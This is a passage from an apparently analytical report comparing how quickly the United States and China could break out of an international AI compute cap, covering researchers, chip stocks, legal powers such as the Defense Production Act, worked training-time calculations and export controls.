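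American security rules could do damage sooner. A secret government project would probably require security clearances, which the United States normally gives only to citizens. The study records education, not nationality, so nobody knows how many of the 1,500 are citizens. If half were shut out, the project would lose access to about a fifth of the traced researchers in America, even if none left the country. It could lose them on the first day, from teams in the middle of a training run. China has much less to lose this way, because 97 percent of the traced researchers who work there also took their first degrees there.

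### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research would make the number of human researchers less important. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Anthropic also benefits from appearing to be ahead, so its figure is better evidence of a rapid change inside one company than of Claude's exact share of the work.

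Even if the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no human time and people moved to the other 74 percent, the same staff could finish only about 35 percent more work. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still supervise Claude and may be giving it the easier tasks. The gain would grow quickly at higher shares, and at 90 percent the same calculation gives ten times as much work.

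Automation favors the country with more chips because each automated researcher runs on chips. China has about 600 more traced researchers than the United States, which has seven times as many chips. If both countries used the same share of their chips to run equally good automated researchers, the United States would catch up once its systems did the work of 700 people and China's did the work of 100. Those 700 would equal only a fifth of the traced American workforce. Anthropic's 26 percent surely doesn't apply to all American research, but if it did, the United States would already have passed that point.

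Better models would increase the advantage, because each chip would produce more useful research. Models are also easier to preserve than teams. During a cap lasting several years, engineers who no longer train large models would get out of practice, change jobs or retire. A stored model would be as capable at the breakout as it was when the cap began. The United States has stronger models to store, including some its companies have never released. China could close much of that gap by stealing one, since trained models are quick to copy, but it would still need chips to run it.

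Under an equal stock cap, the American advantage in chips would disappear and the quality of the stored models would matter more. If American models could do twice as much research per chip, the United States would overtake China once China's AI systems did the work of 600 people. If the cap also required both countries to delete their strongest models, the size of the human workforce would matter more again, which would favor China.

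Automation might shift the balance more slowly for two reasons. Automated researchers need the same chips as the experiments they propose, so a country can't use most of its chips to run the researchers. And as long as people have to choose which experiments are worth running, abundant AI labor makes good human judgment more valuable. In that case, automation would first reduce the value of China's large supply of graduates, while the few hundred people with experience of the largest training runs would become harder to replace.

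## How quickly each state could direct its industry

China's government has much more power over its companies than the American government has, but it probably couldn't start a breakout project any sooner. China's chips are scattered among many owners and include types that don't work well together, while a few American companies already run very large clusters of matching chips. A project of useful size could probably start computing after about ten weeks in the United States and sixteen in China.

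### Beijing's powers

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the Chinese state requisition private property after it declares a mobilization. It would seldom need this power, because it owns the three big telecom operators, which also run cloud services, and private companies rely on officials for permits and loans. Since early 2026, some of these companies' AI staff have also needed official permission to travel abroad.

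In 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The commission's head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies", according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. One official can therefore settle many of the disputes between ministries that might slow a breakout.

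China also has plenty of public money for AI. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) describes a national venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing, as well as funds run by provinces and state enterprises that invest alongside private firms. Money would be less useful in a breakout lasting a few months, because China couldn't buy the high-bandwidth memory it lacks.

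China's closest equivalent to a national pool of chips is the National Unified Computing Power Network, which Beijing launched in 2022 to share computing power across the country. Sharing is limited because different chips are not interchangeable. Developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's. In a standard training run, the chips also exchange results every few seconds, so faster chips have to wait for slower ones.

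Developers can reduce waiting time by letting each data centre train separately for a while and then merging the results. CSIS reports that Chinese companies already train some models across several sites, but it thinks the approach still needs breakthroughs. For now, the network would be more useful for experiments, post-training and running finished models than for one very large training run.

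### What Chinese orders have produced

Beijing has tried to centralize science policy before. In 2018 it gave the Ministry of Science and Technology responsibilities from 15 other state bodies. The ministry got bogged down in administration, and in 2023 Beijing moved much of the work elsewhere. CSIS calls the 2018 change "a classic centralization overreach", and Beijing took five years to reverse it.

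Data centres are a more direct test. The central government encouraged local governments to build computing capacity somewhat ahead of demand, and by November 2025 more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres, according to Tao. This led to a lot of construction but spread the chips across the country. Many of the sites in western China are still used mostly for storage and general-purpose computing, and ChinaTalk assumes that most of China's chips are idle or not yet online.

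Idle chips would help a breakout because nobody would have to give them up. But a project would still have to find them, check that they work, and either move them or limit itself to tasks that small clusters can do.

Officials have also pushed data centres to replace foreign chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered large data centres electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent if they used Chinese chips. Tao reports that by late 2025 any data centre with government support had to use only Chinese chips, and projects already under way had to replace their foreign ones.

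The order doesn't cover purely private data centres, and Nvidia still had about a third of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Beijing had more success in keeping out Nvidia's H200s. Stopping a shipment is much easier than getting a Chinese chip to do the same work, as DeepSeek found with its R2 model.

Substitution could eventually make a breakout easier by giving China a more uniform stock of chips. For now, it leaves the country with two large chip families, and officials are trying to get rid of the better one.

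CSIS rightly argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips with one developer, and this is a good standard for judging central command. It thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips and later match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. Huawei's site at Horinger has reached the lower figure, since its 81,000 H100e would be about 105,000 chips if they were all 910Cs.

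No known Chinese site is close to the higher figures, however, and the American clusters have grown faster than expected. Colossus 2 has about seven times as many H100e as Horinger, Ulanqab, Wuhu and Zhangbei combined. CSIS suggests that China could hide larger clusters at aluminium smelters or near large dams, where a data centre's electricity use would attract less attention.

### Washington's powers

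The most important American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

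The powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act differ greatly in legal strength. The government regularly uses priority orders to get products that a company already sells ahead of other customers. Its powers to force a company to accept new kinds of contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities are much less tested. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

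A breakout project would need computing power, a strong model and people. The law helps most with computing power. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already rent out chips, so the government could plausibly demand to be served before their other customers. It would have a weaker case for making a developer train a new model. The regulations normally let companies refuse orders for something they don't supply, and Rozenshtein thinks courts might treat even a retrained model as a new product.

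The act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government would have no control over researchers under the act, and they could resign on the day the order arrived. A former engineer at a leading AI company argues that a determined government could change any law that stood in its way, but that such companies "are not steel foundries" (jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*). The argument is persuasive, because a steel mill keeps most of its value if a few dozen people leave, while a large training run might fail.

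The act's powers can also lapse, as they did from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

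The stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets the current expiry date at 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap act in early September. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that Congress hadn't agreed on a replacement at the end of November, although another short extension seemed inevitable.

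A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The restriction would hardly slow a breakout, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

### What American orders have produced

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal eight weeks later. In 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire, so a president who seized data centres today would have a weak legal case. But a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on Colossus 2 would take about three weeks, so the government could finish it before a court ruled the seizure illegal.

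The pandemic shows how fast an order can work when a company is willing. On 27 March 2020 President Trump ordered the use of the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The company had already begun working with a ventilator maker, Ventec, a week earlier. A contract followed on 8 April, less than two weeks after the order, and the two companies finished all 30,000 machines nearly five months later, around the start of September. General Motors had never made ventilators, whereas an American AI company would be doing its usual work on a larger scale.

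Cooperation between many companies has been slower. In June 2026, President Trump invoked the part of the act that allows voluntary agreements to increase munitions production during the war with Iran. The responsible Pentagon official had been trying to launch such an agreement since about the previous September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, so it took roughly nine months to get to a presidential memo. A breakout project that pooled chips from rival AI companies would have to settle similar questions about secrets, payment and control.

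The act's subsidies are less relevant to a quick breakout. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that much of a $1 billion fund Congress provided in 2025 has gone to energy, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. Such projects might power data centres in a few years.

The best evidence on AI companies comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 officials gave the company until that Friday to drop its conditions. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

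Anthropic held out, and the Pentagon formally declared it a supply-chain risk in early March. Defense contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The Pentagon had used two legal authorities, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a California judge ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a Washington appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

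The government punished Anthropic within two weeks, but after seven months it was removing Claude from government systems instead of using it on the government's terms. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks. A government that forced an unwilling developer to join a breakout would have the same worry about the resulting model.

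Courts might not slow a breakout much, though. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. But in the Anthropic case, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because the country was at war. Judges would probably be at least as cautious about intervening in a race with China.

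The US government may not need to compel companies to cooperate. Several leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February 2026, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work, according to Rozenshtein. A breakout could start at xAI's Colossus 2, which the company built at record speed without a government order, while legal disputes over other companies' chips continued.

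### How long a project would take to start

The ranges below are judgments, because neither country has tried to assemble such a project. The low figures are for taking over one existing cluster with its owner's help, and the high figures are for a national pool. The totals exclude staffing because it happens alongside the other steps.

| Step | United States (weeks) | China (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
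| Political decision | 1–8 | 1–4 |
| Legal order and company response | 0–4 | 0–1 |
| Freeing and moving chips | 1–6 | 1–16 |
| Technical integration | 1–8 | 1–16 |
| Staffing | 1–6 | 1–4 |
| Total without staffing | 3–26 | 3–37 |

China might save up to seven weeks on the political and legal steps, but it could lose much more time on the hardware. A cloud company can stop a customer's job in minutes, but a project that collects chips from dozens of cities has to ship them, install them and find the broken ones. Engineers then have to make the network reliable and adapt the software, which takes longer with several types of chip. Security clearances and resignations could make American staffing slower.

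The share of chips committed depends on how long the government is willing to wait. The table applies these judgments to the middle estimates of chip stocks in mid-2026, 22 million H100e for the United States and 3 million for China.

| Project | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One existing site | 5% (1.1 million H100e) after 3 weeks | 3% (90,000) after 3 weeks |
| Middle estimate | 15% (3.3 million) after 10 weeks | 10% (300,000) after 16 weeks |
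| National pool | 40% (8.8 million) after 26 weeks | 50% (1.5 million) after 37 weeks |

The middle estimate for the United States is slightly more than one leading developer's share. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 were about 12 percent of the American stock. Reaching 40 percent would require most of the leading developers to join and many cloud customers to lose their service.

Ten percent of China's stock is about the computing power of all the 910C supernodes that Huawei says are in use, and half is roughly that of all the chips China has made itself. The Chinese ceiling is higher because officials could take chips from more owners and keep them for longer, but much of that pool would be useful only for experiments and running models.

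At the middle estimates, the American project has eleven times as much computing power as the Chinese one, more than the sevenfold difference in national stocks. With national pools, the ratio falls to about six. China's wider authority therefore helps most in a long breakout, when it has time to gather chips and make them work together.

A cap could change these figures before any breakout began. If it required both countries to declare their clusters, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement does, each government would know where nearly all its chips were. This would save China more time because its stock is more scattered. Under an equal stock cap of 300,000 H100e, either country could keep its whole stock in a few buildings. The committed share could then approach 100 percent in either country if its government suspended all other AI services.

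## The two breakout times compared, now and after years of a cap

If both countries broke out today and each needed a training run ten times the size of the largest publicly known one, the United States would probably finish in seven or eight months and China in one to two years. China has about a seventh as many chips but would take only two to three times as long, because much of the work doesn't depend on the number of chips. After three to five years of a cap, the gap could be as large as it is now or shrink to a couple of weeks, depending on the design of the cap and, above all, on whether research into more efficient training continues. These figures follow from assumptions and are not forecasts.

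### A worked example

This example uses the chip stocks at the end of 2025, roughly 14.4 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which also finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, developers reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2026, so the example fits a cap set slightly below the present frontier.

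Each H100e performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization, and each country commits 10 percent of its chips. The computing times are then:

United States: 5 × 10²⁷ / (1.44 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 8.7 × 10⁶ seconds, or 100 days

China: 5 × 10²⁷ / (0.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 720 days

If deciding, assembling the chips, post-training and testing add 180 days to each country's computing time, the totals are 280 days for the United States and about 900 for China, and the ratio falls from about seven to about three. If China commits 50 percent of its chips, its computing time falls to 145 days and its total to 325, only 45 days more than the American total.

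Ten percent is a natural share for the United States, since OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 12 percent of the American stock at the end of 2025. Fifty percent would be drastic for China, which would have to divert half of its AI chips from their ordinary uses for about five months. The 180 days are the least certain input because nobody has assembled such a project.

With the mid-2026 stocks of 22 million H100e in the United States and 3 million in China, the total breakout times fall to 246 and 662 days, respectively. Both stocks grew by about half in six months, which shortened the US breakout by about a month and China's by about eight months. The same percentage growth saves China more days because computing takes up more of its breakout time.

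### Larger projects start later

In the example, both countries have the same delay regardless of the project's size, but a larger project takes longer to assemble. The next table uses the mid-2026 stocks, 90 days of finishing work, and the committed shares and starting times estimated earlier for each kind of project.

| Project | United States: computing (days) | United States: total (days) | China: computing (days) | China: total (days) |
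|---|---|---|---|---|
| One existing site | 132 | 243 | 1,608 | 1,719 |
| Middle estimate | 44 | 204 | 482 | 684 |
| National pool | 16 | 288 | 97 | 446 |

The fastest option for the United States is the middle-sized project, which would finish the computing on day 114, more than two months before a national pool could start. China would be fastest with the national pool, despite waiting 37 weeks for it, because the extra chips save more than a year of computing. With each country using its fastest option, breakout would take the United States 204 days and China 446 days, about 2.2 times as long.

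A project could also start on the first chips it gathered and add others as they became ready. That would shorten the totals for the national pools, and China would gain most.

To finish first, China would need a head start equal to the difference between the totals. If it began in secret and the United States responded only on discovering the project, China would need to go undetected for about eight months with a national pool and sixteen with the middle-sized project.

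### Testing the assumptions

The following table uses the simpler case again, with 10 percent of the mid-2026 stocks and 180 days of other work, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | United States (days) | China (days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 662 | 2.7 |
| Low American and high Chinese chip stock | 265 | 488 | 1.8 |
| High American and low Chinese chip stock | 236 | 903 | 3.8 |
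| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 187 | 228 | 1.2 |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 838 | 5,003 | 6.0 |
| 60 days of other work | 126 | 542 | 4.3 |
| 365 days of other work | 431 | 847 | 2.0 |
| Chinese project uses only Ascend chips | 246 | 1,066 | 4.3 |
| Largest known site in each country | 278 | 1,966 | 7.1 |

The size of the training run affects the comparison more than the uncertainty about chip stocks does, although analysts mostly argue about stocks. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the two countries would finish about six weeks apart. For a run a hundred times larger, China would need almost 14 years if its chip stock stayed fixed. China would acquire more chips in that time, so the 14-year figure mainly shows that a breakout of that size would depend on its chip factories.

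The test of chip quality depends on how utilization is measured. The example assumes 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed, which is about 20 percent of its 8-bit speed, since the rated 8-bit speed is twice as high. Cunningham's estimates imply 8-bit utilization of 22 percent for Nvidia's GB300s and 11 percent for Huawei's Ascends. At that lower rate, a Chinese project that used only Ascends would take 1,066 days. About half of China's chips are Nvidia's, so the real delay would probably be smaller if the project could get those chips.

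Huawei's Ascend chips could also improve. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which developers run demanding workloads on the chips, find weaknesses in Huawei's software and help the company fix them. Nvidia's software improved this way. But a cap on large training runs would interrupt the loop, because many weaknesses appear only when tens of thousands of chips work on one job. Huawei would then enter a breakout with software that nobody had tested at the necessary scale.

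Network limits could hurt China more than slow chips would. The 300,000 H100e in its middle-sized project exceed the combined capacity of the four largest known Chinese sites, which is about 214,000. If China could use only Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, the run would take almost five years even at 40 percent utilization, and about nine at the Ascends' estimated utilization. If Horinger grows to the 141,000 H100e that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, the nine years would fall to about five. The United States, limited to Colossus 2, would need 98 days.

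Training across several sites would avoid most of this delay if it worked. If merging results between distant sites wasted a quarter of the computing power, China's computing time on 300,000 H100e would rise from 482 to 643 days, far less than training at Horinger alone would take.

Communication within a site matters too. Huawei's Atlas 950 links 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system, so data passing between distant chips has to use shared links. Nvidia's systems also slow down between racks, as each chip in its current 72-chip racks can send data nine times as fast to chips in the same rack as to chips in other racks. Epoch AI notes that large Huawei systems may suit mixture-of-experts models fairly well, because these models exchange many tiny messages and depend less on the bandwidth of each link.

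### Results under the three caps

Neither a training-run cap nor a proportional freeze changes the American advantage in chips. On the day either one begins, the breakout times are the same as they would be without it. In the simple case, they are 246 days for the United States and 662 days for China.

An equal stock cap of 1 million H100e removes the advantage. Under a cap this low, a government that decided to break out could commit nearly all of its chips. Both countries would then need 145 days of computing and 325 days in total. For China, this is less than half the 662 days it needs today with 10 percent of its stock, so the cap would do little to prevent a Chinese breakout. A stock cap lengthens a country's breakout time only if the cap is below the number of chips the country would otherwise commit.

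The equal cap would also narrow the gap in chip quality. China had about 1.1 million H100e of legally imported and smuggled foreign chips at the end of 2025, most of them Nvidia's. It could fill its whole allowance with these and give up its Ascends, although some of the smuggled chips would be hard to gather and repair.

With stocks equal, the advantage shifts to the country that can make more chips. At 2026 rates, Nvidia's output would replace 1 million H100e in 16 days. The United States receives only part of that output but also buys other companies' chips. At its actual intake of 44,000 H100e a day, it would need 23 days. Huawei would need about 14 months. It would need two years without foreign memory, and more than eight years if it made only chips with Chinese HBM.

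Faster production helps only if the chips arrive before the run ends. A restarted production line takes five months to deliver its first chips, but 1 million H100e can finish the run slightly sooner, in 145 days. If assembly delayed the run by two months, American deliveries would save about three weeks. They would matter much more with a lower ceiling or a larger run.

The table below shows this for computing time alone. A chip-day is one day of work by one H100e. The run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes 145 million chip-days, and a run ten times as large takes 1,447 million. The computing time T satisfies N × T + g × (T − 150)² / 2 = the required chip-days, where N is the stock of H100e and g is the number added each day from day 150. The g term applies only when T is longer than 150 days. The United States receives 44,000 H100e a day with Taiwan's supply and none without it. China makes 1,400 a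 day. In this calculation, both countries commit all their chips, start computing at once and install new chips on arrival.

| Ceiling and run | United States with Taiwan's supply (days) | United States without it (days) | China (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| 300,000 H100e, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 211 | 482 | 370 |
| 1 million H100e, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 371 | 1,447 | 973 |

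With a ceiling of 300,000 H100e, the United States finishes its breakout more than five months before China if Taiwan supplies it, but almost four months after China if Taiwan doesn't. If only new Chinese chips with HBM are counted, China would take 437 days and still finish before the United States without Taiwanese supply.

The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a similar argument about a shooting war. In its scenario, everyone would probably lose access to Taiwanese production while Chinese factories kept working, since they would be hard to stop without bombing them. The essay also argues that China probably wouldn't gain much from capturing TSMC, because the company's engineers might refuse to cooperate. The US breakout times in the table would apply even if China gained nothing from TSMC.

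The result assumes that both countries destroyed their surplus chips. If they had only stored them, the United States could bring nearly 22 million H100e back into use as fast as it could power them, and Taiwan would matter much less.

### Three to five years later

The comparison depends more on training efficiency as years pass. If methods improve threefold a year, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls 27-fold in three years and 243-fold in five. Matching the capability of the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would then take about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years and 2 × 10²⁵ after five.

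The next table shows total breakout times after three years, again assuming 180 days of other work. Each country commits 10 percent of its chips, except under the equal cap, where each commits all of them.

| Cap | Research stopped: United States / China (days) | Research continues: United States / China (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run cap | 187 / 325 to 387 | 180 / 185 to 188 |
| Proportional freeze | 246 / 662 | 182 / 198 |
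| Equal cap of 1 million H100e | 325 / 325 | 185 / 185 |

Under a proportional freeze with continuing research, the gap between the two countries' breakout times shrinks from 416 days to 16. After five years it would be less than two days. The United States still has seven times as many chips as China, but neither country needs many chips to reach the level that was originally forbidden.

The estimates for the training-run cap depend on a forecast of chip stocks at the end of 2029. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100e a year by 2028. If output grows steadily until then and levels off afterwards, and three-quarters of it goes to the United States, the American stock would reach about 210 million H100e. This growth is slower than the 2.5-fold yearly increase in new capacity that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. China would have perhaps 7 to 10 million if it relied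 on domestically made memory, so the American advantage in chips would grow from 7 times to between 20 and 30 times. If China instead kept receiving a tenth of the world's new chips, partly through imports and smuggling, the ratio would stay near seven.

The committed share could also rise under a training-run cap without any government order. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If, as in an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. An American project could then get most of the country's chips by taking over the two companies' work. But they rent most of their chips, so the cloud providers that own them would also have to cooperate. A cap on training would give the companies less reason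 to acquire so many chips, though they would still need some to serve customers.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing chip stocks affect an agreement. As compute grows during a pause, a country that advances in secret passes the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last through month 18.9. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is sound. It also applies to better training methods, which shorten a breakout even if chip stocks stay fixed.

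The 180 days of other work could shrink as well. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors. If permitted models cut the other work to 90 days, a proportional freeze without further research would give totals of 156 and 572 days. The ratio would rise from 2.7 to 3.7, because work that doesn't depend on chips makes up more of the total for the country with more chips. If efficiency research continued as well, the totals after three years would be 92 and 108 days, and neither country would have much time to react to the other.

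An expiry date could have a similar effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand. They could sign contracts, reserve power and rehearse the assembly of a cluster. But if the cap had led owners to dismantle their data centres, a project might have to build one first. The paper gives a build time of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre to date and twelve for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale.

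### What the shrinking gap measures

The totals measure how soon each country reaches a fixed level of capability, not how far each could get in a given time. If both countries broke out under a proportional freeze and spent 180 days on other work and the remaining 185 days of the year computing, the United States could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and China 1.9 × 10²⁷. The conversion used earlier, which is based on estimates that ChinaTalk reports, would put the American model about nine months ahead. Better methods don't change that result if both countries have them.

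A proportional freeze with continuing research would preserve the American lead in an open-ended race but almost remove it in a race to a fixed level. Which race matters depends on the danger the cap is meant to prevent. If the forbidden level is the ability to design a biological weapon, a country that reaches it 16 days later can design one too, and a better American model does little to reduce the threat. If it is the ability of AI to improve itself, both countries would reach it at nearly the same time, but the United States would have seven times as many chips to run the systems that followed.

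### The strongest case that a cap freezes the American lead

The American lead is safest under a proportional freeze in which factories make only replacement chips, efficiency research stops and neither country may train models as strong as the best existing ones. The United States would keep seven times China's stock of chips, and the computation needed for a breakout wouldn't fall. Breakout times could therefore stay near 246 days for the United States and 662 days for China for years.

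China might even struggle to keep its share. According to Epoch AI, AI chips last several years, though exact figures are disputed. If the average is five years, the United States would need about 4.4 million H100e of replacements a year and China 600,000. Without foreign memory, Huawei can sustain only about 500,000 a year, most of them without HBM. China's stock would shrink slightly at first, and the part suitable for training would shrink faster, until domestic memory production caught up later in the decade. Replacement orders would also keep American suppliers producing about 12,000 H100e a day, so in a breakout they could expand working lines and wouldn't face the five-month restart.

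The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions, since it bans efficiency research and could limit chip production. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The draft limits new training to far less compute than the leading American models have already used, so China couldn't legally train a model to match them. China could still use the open American models, and distillation within the draft's post-training limit might narrow the gap.

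A cap set at the level of the best existing models would protect the lead in models for less time. Gan argues that a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead in months suggests, because a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Suppose, for illustration, that China is seven months behind and initially makes a month's progress each month, half through its own research and half by learning from American models. If the half that comes from learning shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, China catches up in 14 × ln 2, or about 9.7 months, instead of seven. The extra delay would have to be far longer to preserve the lead in models through a cap of three to five years.

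### The strongest case that a cap helps China catch up

China gains most from a cap that holds both countries to the same low stock of finished accelerators but does not restrict memory plants, phone processors or efficiency research. Such a cap eliminates the American advantage in chips on the first day. Over the following years, Nvidia's production lines stand idle or switch to other products, while China builds the memory industry it lacks today.

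In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, enough to replace 1 million H100e in 20 to 30 days. That is almost as fast as Nvidia, which would take 16 days at its 2026 rate. Under the lower forecast of Chinese memory capacity, Huawei would need four to seven weeks. Both countries would also have to wait months for restarted lines to deliver, so the remaining difference in production would matter little. SMIC could supply enough logic dies for a smaller expansion if it switched its advanced lines to Ascends and made 20 million dies a year. With enough memory and packaging, those dies would make 10 million Ascend 950s, or about 5 million H100e. Huawei is also building its own factories, according to Patel and colleagues.

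China would be learning from American models at the same time and would probably reach the permitted level within a year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes the same problem with a country outside an agreement, which would be on roughly equal footing once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit. A country inside the agreement could carry out that run legally. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, China could complete the run in 48 days with a tenth of its mid-2026 chip stock. If Taiwan's factories then became unavailable, China could have similar models to the United States, an equal stock of chips, and higher chip production.

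One weakness of this case is that a cap low enough to idle Nvidia's suppliers would also remove most of the demand for Chinese HBM, so China would reach the 2030 figures only if the state paid for memory plants with few lawful customers. The case also depends on timing, because if Nvidia kept growing until 2028 and then held its output steady, it would still make about seven times as much computing power as Huawei would in the optimistic scenario for 2030. American packaging plants due to open by then could also reduce the dependence on Taiwan, but their owners might cancel them if a cap ended accelerator orders.

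### The conditions that decide between them

A ban on new chip production can help either country, depending on the cap. It preserves the American lead under a proportional freeze, because it stops China from adding chips. Under a low equal cap, it removes the main American advantage if it also leads owners to dismantle their chip factories.

| What the agreement covers | If it sets strict limits | If it sets none |
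|---|---|---|
| Production of chips and memory | Preserves a sevenfold lead under a freeze; weakens the American advantage under an equal cap | Favors the United States now, provided Taiwan supplies it; China could narrow the gap by 2030 |
| Efficiency research | Large chip stocks keep their value | Times to a fixed level converge to within weeks |
| Models below the cap | The United States keeps stronger models trained earlier; human researchers matter more | China catches up to the permitted level; automated research favors the country with more chips |

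Efficiency research has the largest effect on the gap between the two countries' breakout times, and even an imperfect ban on it would change that gap. Suppose a ban halved the pace of research, so that three years brought as much progress as 18 months do now. The computation needed would then fall about fivefold over three years instead of 27-fold. Under a proportional freeze, breakout would take about 193 days for the United States and 273 for China, a gap of 80 days, compared with 16 without the ban.

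## Whether export controls could continue under a cap

Export controls could continue under a compute cap, and Washington would probably want to keep most of them, because they are a large part of why a Chinese breakout would take so long. Beijing could reasonably object that a cap combined with controls would make its chip shortage permanent. Selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would cut its breakout time from about 662 days to 421. Selling it only replacements for worn-out chips would make much less difference. Under a low cap on chip stocks, controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than controls on chips.

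### From the 2022 ban to the H200

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, McGuire explains. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and later negotiated similar limits with Japan and the Netherlands. Nvidia responded with chips just below the limits. The government tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed the still weaker H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in 2024.

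The second Trump administration has eased some controls in exchange for a concession from China or a share of sales. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. A month later it approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and take 25 percent of the proceeds.

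The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. BIS now reviews such exports case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. Sellers must certify that exports won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. A seller's shipments of any chip model to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that model to American customers. This limits China's supply of each model relative to America's, but not China's total computing power.

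### Few deliveries and a reluctant buyer

By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

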